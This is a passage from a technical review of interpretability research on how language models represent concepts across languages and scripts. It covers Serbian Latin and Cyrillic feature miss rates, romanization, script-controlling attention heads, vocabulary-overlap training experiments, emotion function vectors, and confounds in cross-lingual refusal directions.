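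The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose label described content rather than form. This gave 1,072 to 2,236 feature-sentence pairs at each of four layers. A miss means that the feature is inactive on another version of the same sentence. The table gives the miss rates in percent for labels by Claude Sonnet.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Unrelated sentence, Serbian Cyrillic |
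|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 77.7 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 87.2 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 94.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 97.3 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was about four times the rate for the English paraphrase. Part of this difference comes from the feature selection. A feature entered the test only if it was active in English and Russian, which favours features that work well in those two languages. Choosing features by their activity in Serbian and Russian, then testing them in English, would show how large this effect is.

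The difference between the Serbian scripts is better evidence. If the selection favours either script, it should be Cyrillic, because the Russian paraphrases are also in Cyrillic. Yet the features missed Cyrillic more often, and the ratio of the Cyrillic miss rate to the Latin one grew from 1.02 at layer 16 to 1.35 at layer 53. The ratio reached 1.34 in Gemma-3-12B and 1.18 in Gemma-3-1B.

A miss does not always mean that the label was wrong. For example, a feature labelled "social media platforms" was active on the English version of a sentence about how tigers climb and swim, but inactive on the Serbian Latin version. Going by its label, it should have been inactive on both. The miss rates therefore measure how consistently features respond to versions of the same sentence, which is not quite the same as how well their labels generalise.

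The parallel data also seems to have affected the paraphrase results. According to the paper's text, paraphrasing the Serbian sentences raises the miss rate by one to three points, but its detailed results show a decrease of 0.7 to 2.6 points. Claude translated the Serbian and Russian paraphrases from the same English paraphrases, so a Serbian paraphrase may resemble the Russian text used to select the features more closely than the Serbian original does.

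Karne attributes the Cyrillic disadvantage to training data. Serbian makes up about 0.2% of a large web collection, compared with 5 to 6% for Russian, and Serbian websites use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. The first study, by contrast, assumed that both scripts were about equally common in everyday use.

An older result suggests that vocabulary is another cause. According to *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024), every model tested answered questions better after training on Serbian text in Latin letters than on the same text in Cyrillic. The difference was largest for BERTić, a model for Serbian and related languages, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens may be too small to cover Cyrillic well. It was smaller for multilingual models, possibly because they had larger vocabularies and had learned more Cyrillic tokens from Russian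 text.

### Language-associated units in romanized text

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, April 2026) seems to contradict the Serbian results. It compares text in its usual script with a romanized version. The languages include Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, with Spanish and English for comparison. The sentences came from FLORES+, and the main model was Llama-3.2-1B.

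The study concerns language-associated units. A unit is either a single neuron or a single SAE feature, and it is associated with a language if it is active mostly in that language. To find such units, the researchers measured the probability P_k that a unit is active on a token of language k, and divided by the sum over all languages:

P′_k = P_k / Σ P_j

H = −Σ P′_k log P′_k

The entropy H is low when a unit is active mainly in a few languages. With four languages, a unit that is active on 40% of the tokens in each has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39. If it is active on 40% of the Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens in each other language, its entropy is 0.33.

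Verma and colleagues discarded neurons that were not often active in any language, then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They kept SAE features that were active in at least 98% of the texts and on at least 10% of the tokens in one of the languages, and assigned each feature to every language where its probability of being active was at least 80% of its highest value.

The researchers romanized the texts with a standard software library, with and without diacritics, and selected units afresh for each version. The overlap between the units for the usual script and those for the romanized text was typically below 0.3, except in Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. The overlap with the English units was almost zero. In Hindi, even removing the diacritics from the romanized text led to a largely different set of units. The researchers conclude that models organise languages by script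 and have no fully abstract representation of a language.

The selection method lowers the overlap in several ways. A feature that responds to Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, counts as language-associated when each language is written in its usual script, but it can't qualify in the romanized data, which contains no Devanagari. The selection also starts by removing units with high entropy, including those active in many languages and in English. This makes a low overlap with English likely regardless of how the model processes the languages.

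Shuffling the words in each sentence leaves their spelling intact, yet the overlap was only about 0.60. This is a more realistic upper limit than 1. The overlap between usual and romanized text rose with model size, from 0.11 in the 1B model to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, but was still far below 0.60.

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the models simply fail to understand romanized text. They asked four models to translate both forms into English and scored each translation by its similarity in meaning to a reference translation.

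| Source language | Llama-3.2-1B, usual script | Llama-3.2-1B, romanized | Llama-3-8B, usual script | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, usual script | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

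The larger models understand romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, so a lack of training data probably does not explain the low overlap for Russian. This argument is much weaker for Hindi, and the models may hardly understand romanized Urdu and Korean at all. In those languages, the low overlap could mean that the models do not recognise the words.

The researchers replaced the activations of Hindi neurons with their average values in English text and measured the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Replacing the neurons selected for Hindi in both scripts raised perplexity by only 5% in Llama-3.2-1B and 6% in Llama-3-8B. Replacing those selected only for Devanagari made the 1B model switch to fluent English and raised the 8B model's perplexity to 7.7 times its normal value. The Devanagari-only neurons therefore seem to control which language and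 script the model writes in.

The paper's main text states that units unaffected by changes in surface form matter most for generating text, but its appendix concludes that, for romanization, the neurons tied to a script matter most. The main text's claim fits the shuffling experiment, where removing the neurons unaffected by a change in word order raised perplexity in Hindi to 2.8 times its normal value in the 1B model. But those neurons depend on the tokens, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

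### Why the two findings are compatible

Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues compared only units selected for their preference for a language. Suppose a sentence activates 60 features, of which 50 represent its content and 10 mark the language and script. If a change of script replaces all 10 markers and leaves the content features alone, the two versions share 50 of 70 features, an overlap of 0.71, which is close to Karne's 0.73, while the overlap of the markers alone is 0.

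The selection rule for SAE features makes this difference especially large. A feature for Olympic athletes could not be active in 98% of the texts in any language, so it could never count as language-associated. The features that pass this test are active in practically every sentence of a language, whatever the topic. Low overlap between them is evidence about how models mark languages and scripts, but only weak evidence about concepts.

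Serbian in Latin letters is also a standard written form, used in newspapers, books and websites. Many Hindi speakers write Hindi in Latin letters too, but they rarely use the diacritics or spellings of a conversion program. A typical letter-by-letter scheme turns किताब (book) into "kitāba", while people usually type "kitab". A model's training data therefore contains far more Serbian Latin than machine-romanized Hindi, and this alone could make its representations of the two Serbian scripts more similar than those of the two Hindi scripts. The higher miss rates for Serbian Cyrillic show a milder version of the same effect within one language.

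Under the cancellation rule, units that mark every text in a contrast set as romanized Hindi normally drop out of the concept direction. Concept directions from Devanagari and romanized text could therefore have a high cosine despite the low overlap in the romanization study.

A direct test would take one contrast set in Serbian, convert it from Cyrillic to Latin letters and compute the concept direction from each version. The language, wording and translation would be identical, so the cosine between the two directions would show how much changing the tokens alone alters the direction. Comparing directions from two random halves of the sentences in the same script would show how much of any difference is due to noise. Neither Karne nor Verma and colleagues computed concept directions.

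### Attention heads that set the output script

A model that represents content similarly in two scripts still has to use one of them when it writes. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the model that determine which script it uses. They studied two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Aya-Expanse, mainly on Hindi and Arabic in their usual scripts and in romanized form.

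Their first method was a difference-in-means steering vector whose concept was the script itself. For each layer, they subtracted the mean activation over 900 sentences in the usual script from the mean over the same sentences in romanized form. Adding the vector to a model's activations changed a Hindi answer from Devanagari to Latin letters while largely keeping its meaning. Subtracting it usually had the opposite effect.

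A vector built from Hindi and Arabic also changed Greek, Thai, Cyrillic and Chinese or Japanese output to Latin letters. Results varied in the other direction. Polish sometimes shifted toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai script and French toward Arabic script. The vector seems to distinguish Latin letters from other scripts, and the language influences which other script appears. Gurgurov and colleagues caution that two languages are a narrow basis for a general direction.

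To locate the choice of script more precisely, they applied activation patching to individual attention heads. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 50 pairs of sentences, one in the usual script and one romanized, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the other run. They then measured how the following margin changed:

m = log Σ exp(z_t) over tokens t in the usual script − log Σ exp(z_t) over tokens t in Latin letters

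Here z_t is the model's score for token t as the next token. A positive margin means the usual script is more probable. Five heads, all between layers 20 and 30 of the model's 32, strongly raised the margin when the researchers transferred the heads' activations from the Devanagari run to the romanized one. Most of the model's 1,024 heads had almost no effect.

The researchers then patched these five heads while the model answered 70 new prompts in romanized Hindi. Patching them only for the first generated token switched the answer to Devanagari in 36% of cases, and patching them throughout the answer switched it every time. Patching only the top three heads, five random heads or the five lowest-ranked heads never switched the script.

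Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters was harder, with success rates of 4% for the first token and 77% for the whole answer. No small group of heads stood out as responsible for Latin output. Setting the ten most influential heads to zero switched 20% of the answers to Devanagari prompts to Latin letters, and switched none from Latin to Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin letters are the model's default and that the heads are needed to write anything else. The other 80% of answers stayed in Devanagari, so other parts of the model can also produce the script.

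The same heads controlled the script in languages that the researchers had not used to find them, including Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. They did so less reliably when the output had to change to Latin letters. The results were also weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because more heads are involved there.

These heads help explain why scripts look more different in the later layers. Karne found that the overlap between Serbian scripts stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output. Gurgurov and colleagues also found that activations for romanized text and text in the usual script became less similar with depth. Late layers prepare the next token, which has to be in one script or the other. Concept directions from two scripts may therefore be less similar in these layers than in the middle of the network, even if the model represents the concept in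 the same way.

In one example, changing the script of the output did not change how the model interpreted the request. The Marathi sentence "Mala ek chhoti gosht sanga" means "tell me a short story", and Llama-3.1-8B responds with a story when the request is in Devanagari. In Latin letters, the Marathi word for story (गोष्ट) and the Hindi word for meat (गोश्त) are both spelled "gosht", though their Devanagari spellings differ. Given the romanized request, the model began to describe something that needs five or six ingredients. When Gurgurov and colleagues patched the heads, the answer appeared in Devanagari but was still about गोश्त.

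Latin letters may also play a role in a model's processing when neither the input nor the output contains them. The researchers applied the logit lens to Llama-2-13B while it converted the Malayalam word for tiger into Devanagari. In the middle and upper layers, the decoded tokens were pieces of the romanized word, "ka", "adu" and "va", before the Devanagari letters appeared. They found the same pattern in the last ten layers of all the models they tested, with Malayalam or Greek words as input and several target scripts.

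Two texts in different scripts may therefore share no tokens but still produce similar activations through a romanized form inside the model. Names and loanwords sound alike in many languages, so for them this surface similarity would remain even in a script-disjoint pair. It is uncertain how much this affects concept directions, because the evidence comes from a task in which the model is explicitly asked to change script, and the logit lens shows only which tokens an activation resembles, not whether the model uses them.

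## Models trained with and without a shared vocabulary

The Serbian and Hindi comparisons changed the text given to already trained models, so they leave open whether a model would connect two languages at all if they shared no tokens during training. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch on pairs of languages and changing only which tokens the two languages shared.

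### One string with two identities

Each token has a number that selects its embedding. Kallini and colleagues tokenized English and a second language with the same tokenizer and then changed some of the numbers. If N is the size of the vocabulary, x a token's number and O′ the set of tokens that the two languages should share, the new number is

x′ = x + N, if the text is in the second language and x is not in O′

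x′ = x, otherwise

With N = 250,000, "actor" might be token 4,000 in English. In Spanish it keeps this number if it belongs to O′. Otherwise it becomes token 254,000, with its own embedding, and the model gets no information that the two words are spelled alike. The tokenizer splits every text in the same places regardless of O′, so uneven tokenization can't explain differences between the models.

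The four conditions differ only in O′:

- Full overlap includes every token that occurs in both languages' training text.
- High-similarity overlap includes the tokens with the most similar meanings in the two languages.
- Low-similarity overlap includes the tokens with the least similar meanings.
- No overlap leaves O′ empty.

The researchers ranked tokens by how similar their meanings are in two languages. For each token, they averaged the activations of an existing multilingual model, XLM-R, over 100 occurrences in each language and computed the cosine between the two averages. The top half of the ranking became the high-similarity set and the bottom half the low-similarity set. English and Spanish share 73,455 tokens, but each half has only about 22,100. The researchers apparently left the other 29,000 out of the ranking, possibly because they were too rare.

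The 24 models cover English paired with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. Each has 85 million parameters excluding embeddings, like the smallest GPT-2, and was trained to predict the next token on 6.6 billion tokens of translated web sentences.

### Results on inference and question answering

Kallini and colleagues then trained every model further on two tasks, using only English examples, and tested it in the second language. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. In XQuAD, it answers questions about a passage, and the F1 score measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. XQuAD has no Swahili version.

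| Second language | XNLI: full | XNLI: high | XNLI: low | XNLI: none | XQuAD F1: full | XQuAD F1: high | XQuAD F1: low | XQuAD F1: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 | 52.8 | 48.6 | 51.6 | 7.5 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 5.1 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 20.4 | 5.7 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 2.7 |
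| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 9.5 | 6.1 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 | – | – | – | – |

The models without overlap did worst for every language pair on both tasks, and most were close to chance on XNLI. Yet they scored 76 to 78% on the English version, about the same as the other models, so they had learned the task but could not do it in the second language.

Full overlap was best in six of the eleven evaluations and high-similarity overlap in four. In the remaining one, Turkish question answering, full overlap had the higher F1 score, but high-similarity overlap gave more exactly correct answers (12.7% compared with 11.9%). The difference between full and high-similarity overlap was not statistically significant in seven of the eleven evaluations.

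Each condition has only one trained model per language pair, and the significance tests compare answers to test questions, not repeated training runs. The 6.7-point lead of high-similarity over full overlap on Turkish XNLI could therefore be partly due to chance in training. Chance is much less likely to explain the effect of removing overlap entirely, which lowered XNLI scores by at least 9.7 points in every language and by more than 30 in Spanish and German.

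### What false friends contribute

Sharing only low-similarity tokens worked about as well as full overlap on Spanish and German XNLI, even though false friends such as the Spanish "pie" (foot) might be expected to confuse a bilingual model. In Chinese and Arabic, it was 7 and 12 points worse than full overlap, but still far better than sharing no tokens.

High-similarity tokens help transfer more, relative to their frequency, than low-similarity tokens do. They make up 10 to 20% of the running text, compared with up to 80% for low-similarity tokens, but led to better transfer in nine of the eleven evaluations.

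The low-similarity set is not a list of false friends, however, because a ranking has a bottom half even if no token changes its meaning. English and Arabic use different scripts, so their shared tokens are probably mostly digits, punctuation and words of one language quoted in the other. A word such as "the" could rank low just because its activation depends heavily on its neighbours.

Kallini and colleagues also computed the cosine between a token's average activations in the two languages, at the sixth of the trained models' 12 layers. They did this for the 500 tokens whose meanings were most similar across the languages and the 500 whose meanings were least similar. If the activations reflect meaning, the cosines should be higher in the first group. With full overlap, they were higher by 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations. Without overlap, the difference was still 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations,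 so even these models had linked some meanings across languages.

When the models shared only low-similarity tokens, the gap disappeared in Spanish and German and reversed in the other four languages, to between −1.0 and −1.6. In those four languages, tokens used in different ways had more similar activations than tokens used in the same way, because only the tokens used differently had a common embedding. An increase in similarity caused by a common embedding reflects the shared vocabulary rather than similar meaning.

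### Dutch and English words with the same spelling

*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues, 2026) separates false friends from cognates. The study uses 2,806 "friends" (cognates and loanwords such as "winter") and 511 false friends such as "brand", which means fire in Dutch. One model shared all word forms that occur in both languages, another only the friends, a third only the false friends and a fourth neither. All four shared names and punctuation, so none kept the two languages' vocabularies fully separate. The models were the size of GPT-2 small, and three quarters of their 400 million training tokens were Dutch.

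For each test word, the researchers averaged its activations separately over 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences and compared the two averages. A shared embedding made the averages more similar whether or not the word meant the same in both languages, and the effect was still present in the last layer. For example, the model gives "brand" similar vectors in Dutch and English because of its spelling. This is the controlled version of the "gift" problem with English and German.

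Activations for the words before the target stayed dissimilar in all four models. These models process text from left to right, so the target cannot affect activations for earlier words. This indicates that a few thousand shared embeddings did not make the models represent Dutch and English sentences similarly in general.

The researchers also measured surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives a word in its context. When the two languages shared the embedding, the models predicted both friends and false friends more easily than control words, whereas bilingual readers have this advantage only with cognates. The estimated advantage was 1.0 bit for friends and 2.6 bits for false friends, which corresponds to about two and six times the probability of control words, respectively.

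Škrjanec and colleagues attribute the advantage of false friends mainly to frequency, because a shared embedding receives training from both languages. Shared meaning cannot explain it, since false friends differ in meaning. When they accounted for a word's frequency in both languages, the advantage fell to 1.2 bits and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). With only 32 test sentences for false friends, though, the remaining difference could be real. The study is also small, with friends and false friends making up only 2.3 to 4.3% of the vocabulary and one trained model per condition.

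### Learning a grammatical rule in another language

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) applied Kallini and colleagues' method to grammar in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs", not with the nearest noun, "donkey". In many simpler sentences, the subject is also the nearest noun, so the sentence fits both rules.

The researchers first trained models on English, German, Russian or Japanese text, either with or without sentences that distinguish the rules. They then trained the models further on English text without such sentences. If the models that had seen such sentences in the first stage chose the correct English verb more often, they must have transferred something from that stage. The table gives this gain in percentage points on CLAMS, a set of 50,400 artificial sentence pairs.

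| Language of the first stage | Full overlap | 1,000 shared tokens | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

In the English row, both stages use English, but without overlap every token has a new number in the second stage. The gain then almost vanished, although the grammar was identical. Sharing 1,000 tokens between the stages restored the gain. These tokens are frequent, covering 60% of the running text in the English case and about half of the second-stage text in the others, so the overlap is larger than it may seem.

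All these effects are small. The best models chose the right verb in about 61% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Overlap increased the gain by an average of 0.144 on a log-odds scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.083 to 0.205, but the English row contributes about 60% of that average. The individual intervals for German, Russian and Japanese include zero, so the evidence that overlap helps a rule transfer between languages is weak. On 130 natural sentence pairs, only English showed a reliable gain.

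Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the network's layers during the second stage and trained only the embeddings. New tokens therefore had to fit into layers that had never processed them, which probably makes a disjoint vocabulary more harmful than in ordinary training. The researchers leave open whether the dependence on vocabulary overlap would remain if more of the model could change.

### Why earlier studies found little effect

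The idea that shared tokens connect languages goes back to work on BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in hidden words. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that a BERT trained only on English transferred name recognition to other languages in proportion to the word pieces the languages shared. It scored almost zero in languages with a different script.

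Two studies soon found that models trained on both languages hardly needed this overlap. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created "Fake-English" by moving every English character to a different range of character codes. Replacing English with it lowered bilingual models' XNLI accuracy by only 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.5 in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian. Shuffling the word order during training hurt much more, reducing Hindi accuracy from 59.6% to 43.1%. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, gave each language's tokens a separate prefix, which lowered scores by about one point on average in French, Russian and Chinese.

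Kallini and colleagues measured drops of about 32 points in Spanish and 27 in Chinese on the same benchmark, so the choice of test doesn't explain the disagreement. Model size probably doesn't either, because Wu and colleagues used models with the same number of coordinates per activation and eight layers instead of 12.

The training objective is a more likely explanation. BERT selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces most of them with a mask token, which is the same in both languages. It replaces a tenth of the selected tokens with random ones, which can come from either language. A model that predicts the next token has neither of these links between the languages. When Wu and colleagues gave each language its own embeddings and output layer and drew random tokens only from the language of the text, the drop in performance grew to 4.5 points.

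Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, removed links between languages, singly and together, in small models trained on English and a copy of English with renumbered tokens. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well its activations matched words and sentences with their counterparts. The score was 0.70 although the languages had no words in common. Giving each language its own position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text, lowered it to 0.30. Separate special tokens or a ban on random token replacements during training had little effect alone, but all three changes together lowered the score to 0.12. In a much larger model, the same three changes reduced it to zero.

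This explains only part of the disagreement. Kallini and colleagues' models encode positions the same way for both languages, so the most important link in Dufter and Schütze's experiment was probably still there. The difference between 4.5 and 30 points is also large.

The mix of languages in the training data also matters. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same type and size as Kallini and colleagues' on two copies of English with disjoint vocabularies. With equal amounts of both, the embeddings of corresponding words had an average cosine of only 0.02, and one model trained on both copies predicted text worse than two separate models trained on half the data each. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the cosine rose to 0.28, and the rarer copy benefited as if it had twice as much data.

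Kallini and colleagues interleaved sentences from both languages in roughly equal numbers. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiments, a balanced mix was less favourable to sharing between languages than an imbalanced one. Large commercial models learn mostly from English but also from many other languages, so they may need shared tokens less than these bilingual models do. However, Schäfer and colleagues' results for real languages did not settle whether imbalance causes the sharing.

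Word overlap between languages can reduce a model's accuracy on grammar. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer in Multilingual Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dhar and Bisazza, 2020) tested agreement in Italian using recurrent networks, an older type of network that processes text word by word. A model trained only on a small Italian corpus was right in 79.8% of cases. Adding a large French corpus lowered accuracy to 74.8% when the languages shared words, but raised it to 85.7% when they did not.

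The order of training also affected alignment. When Dhar and Bisazza trained on French first and then Italian, with disjoint vocabularies, the two languages' word vectors were almost completely unaligned. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained on one language after the other, which may be why their models depended so strongly on vocabulary overlap. Nobody has varied the objective, the language mix and the order of training in one experiment, so it is uncertain how much each contributes to the disagreement between studies.

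### Shared tokens as a cause and as an artifact

These experiments show that a shared token can raise the similarity between two languages' concept directions in two ways. During training, it can lead a model to learn a truly shared representation of the concept. After training, it can occur in both contrast sets and make their directions look alike as an artifact of the measurement, even if the model represents the concept separately in each language.

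The additive model separates the two effects, because training determines the concept part C and the researcher's choice of texts determines the surface part S. The following figures are invented:

| Training | Texts used to compute the directions | C, S, U | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared tokens | with words in common | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 |
| shared tokens | without words in common | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 |
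| no shared tokens | any | 0.05, 0, 0.95 | 0.05 |

Changing the texts removes the artifact and lowers the cosine from 0.67 to 0.50. The further drop to 0.05 is the effect of training, and measuring it requires a different model, trained without a shared vocabulary. Controls at measurement time, such as deleting homographs or choosing two languages with different scripts, address only the artifact. For example, English and Chinese contrast sets may share no tokens, but the model probably saw English words, names and digits in Chinese text throughout its training.

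Kallini and colleagues' results suggest that the causal effect is real. In the Chinese model with high-similarity overlap, only 8.5% of the tokens in the Chinese XNLI test are shared with English, so the model had to use Chinese-only tokens for the rest. It still scored 60.4% on the test, compared with 36.4% without overlap. Some shared tokens may still be decisive for particular questions, which one could check by scoring only the questions that contain no shared tokens.

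A concept direction is still shared between languages even if overlap between them caused the sharing. A probe built in English would also work in Chinese because the model represents the concept similarly in both. The cause of the sharing matters for predictions about other models and languages, for example when a new tokenizer separates the languages or when text in one of them rarely quotes English.

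These studies measured how well a task or a rule transfers, how predictable words are and how similar the activations of individual tokens are, but none computed concept directions. The loss of about 30 points on XNLI therefore can't be converted into a value for C or S or used to correct a published cosine.

Poor transfer also does not prove that two languages have unrelated concepts. Wu and colleagues found that a linear map can align the activations of BERT models trained separately on different languages quite well. If a model represented Chinese as a rotated version of English, a classifier trained on English would fail on Chinese and the cosine between the concept directions could be near zero, even though the relations among concepts were the same. Fitting a probe after rotating one language's activations onto the other's would distinguish this case from real separation.

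Kallini and colleagues' design could show whether training with a shared vocabulary makes concept directions more similar across languages. A researcher could compute a direction for a simple concept, such as negation, in English and Chinese in each of their four models for that pair, using texts that share no tokens. A higher cosine between the two directions in the models with vocabulary overlap would then come from training rather than from the texts. Ruling out chance would require several training runs per condition, and models this small may not represent more complex concepts, such as the refusal of harmful requests.

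## Emotion and refusal directions from translated prompts

Researchers cannot retrain a large model with a different vocabulary, so for complex concepts such as emotions and refusal they have to control the texts and prompts. Studies of these two concepts reported some of the highest similarities between languages, but each result is open to a different objection. The emotion study used sentences that people wrote in each language but put them inside an English prompt. The refusal study compared directions from prompts translated from English.

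### An English prompt around every sentence

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (August 2026) derives its emotion vectors from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian sentences in *BRIGHTER*, a collection by Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025). For these five languages, *BRIGHTER* contains social media posts, for example from Reddit for English and German, YouTube for Spanish and Weibo for Chinese. Speakers of each language labelled the posts with emotions such as joy, anger and fear. Translation therefore can't have copied the quirks of an English dataset into the other languages. Emoji may still be a surface feature that the languages share, because they are the same characters in a Russian post and a Chinese one.

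The prompts around these sentences are much less independent. The German test prompt has an English instruction, two copies of the English list of emotions, and English headings for the input and the answer. Only the sentence to classify is German. In the printed example, 35 of the 50 words are English and would be the same for every language. To extract the vectors, the researchers added five solved examples to the prompt. They show this longer version only for English, but if the other languages follow the German test prompt, each example also ends in an English label such as "fear".

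The vectors are function vectors, computed without subtraction by averaging the outputs of the selected attention heads over many prompts at the last token, the colon after "Answer". They therefore retain whatever the prompts have in common, including the instruction, the list of labels, the colon and the fact that an English emotion word should come next.

The choice of heads does not remove the format either. The researchers selected them on a simple extraction task unrelated to emotion. They shuffled the labels in the examples and measured how much each head helped the model recover the right answer. They then used the same 20 heads in Qwen and the same 5 in Llama for every language. These heads may well carry information about the task, but nothing in the selection prevents them from also carrying information about the layout.

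### How much of the cosine the format could supply

For comparison, *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a mean cosine of 0.90 between function vectors from the same type of format. It covers seven relations between words, such as opposites, plurals and translations, each presented as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The 0.90 therefore comes mostly from pairs of prompts about different relations. But vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

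The vectors still clustered by format even when the model had to answer multiple-choice prompts with the word itself instead of a letter. The format also influenced how the vectors changed the output. When the researchers added the vector for opposites to an ambiguous prompt ending in "salty", the version from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The version from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

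The yardstick gives a rough estimate for the emotion vectors. If the format supplies 0.90 of a vector's squared length, the emotion task and the language supply only 0.10. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines between languages are 0.94 to 0.96, which would mean that two languages share 40 to 60% of this remainder. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines range from 0.85 to 0.93, on both sides of 0.90, so the format could supply all of the similarity.

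The estimate is uncertain because the 0.90 comes from another model and from question-and-answer prompts without an instruction. It also compares individual prompts, whereas the emotion vectors are averages over many prompts. Averaging removes noise and usually raises cosines, so the right reference value for the emotion vectors may be higher than 0.90. It could also be lower in a smaller model or with a different number of heads. Vectors from heads selected to represent a relation in the same way across formats still had a mean cosine of 0.55 within a format, so some influence of the format is hard to avoid.

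Each emotion vector averages over sentences with different emotions, so at best it represents the task of naming the emotions in a sentence, not a particular emotion such as anger or joy. The prompt describes this task in the same English words every time, so the five vectors could be almost identical even if the model recognised anger in German and in Chinese by completely separate means.

The transfer results have the same weakness. The researchers added the vectors to Qwen3-8B while it classified new sentences with no examples in the prompt. They measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives every emotion equal weight. On German sentences, the model scored 16.9 without a vector, 41.9 with the German vector, 44.1 with the English one and 41.3 with the Chinese one. In a harder version, the prompt also listed colours and nations and gave no instruction. Without a vector,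 the model then scored 0.5 and sometimes answered with a colour such as "yellow". The English vector raised the score to 38.2.

Some of this gain must come from making the model choose from the list of emotions at all, and that list is the same English text in every prompt. A vector from any of the five languages could make the model choose from the list without helping it recognise an emotion in German.

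A comparison with ordinary examples in the prompt supports this interpretation. Qwen3-8B scored 66.6 on English sentences when the five examples were in English and 51.8 when they were in Russian. When vectors replaced the examples, it scored 53.7 with the English vector and 52.1 with the Russian one. Language therefore mattered much less with vectors than with examples, as one would expect if the vector mainly keeps what the prompts have in common. Differences between the English and Russian datasets, such as how often each emotion occurs, could also explain part of the pattern.

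To measure the contribution of the format, researchers could compute a vector for another task, such as naming the colour in a sentence, with the same layout in every language. Its cosine with the emotion vector would be the baseline for the comparison between languages. They could also subtract the activations for emotion prompts with shuffled labels, which would cancel the layout and much of the instruction. Another option is to translate the instruction, headings and labels, although the prompts would still share a structure.

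Emotion features can also be found without a prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, took words that English and Chinese speakers associate with 26 emotions and collected the SAE features that were active on these words in each language. A shared instruction or answer format can't make the two sets similar, and the words have no letters in common. But the sets are so large that many features would overlap by chance. In Gemma-2-9B, they contained 8,249 English and 7,947 Chinese features out of about 16,000. Two random selections of this size would share about 4,000 features, a Jaccard similarity of about a third. A shared feature is therefore weak evidence that the model represents an emotion in the same way in both languages.

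### Where the refusal prompts come from

For their refusal directions, Wang and colleagues did subtract activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They recorded the activations at the chat template that follows the request. In Llama-3.1-8B, this part consists of five tokens: an end marker for the user's message, the English word "assistant" with a marker on each side, and a blank line. These tokens follow both harmful and harmless prompts, so their main effect cancels, and the template is a much smaller problem here than in the emotion study.

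The end of the template raises a different problem, because the model is about to write the first word of its answer. Wang and colleagues listed the words with which the models typically begin a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are "I" in English, "Ich" in German and 我 in Chinese, which all mean "I". If answers to harmless requests begin this way less often, the difference between the two groups will partly reflect starting with a first-person pronoun. That part could be similar across languages, although it concerns the wording of refusals rather than the decision to refuse.

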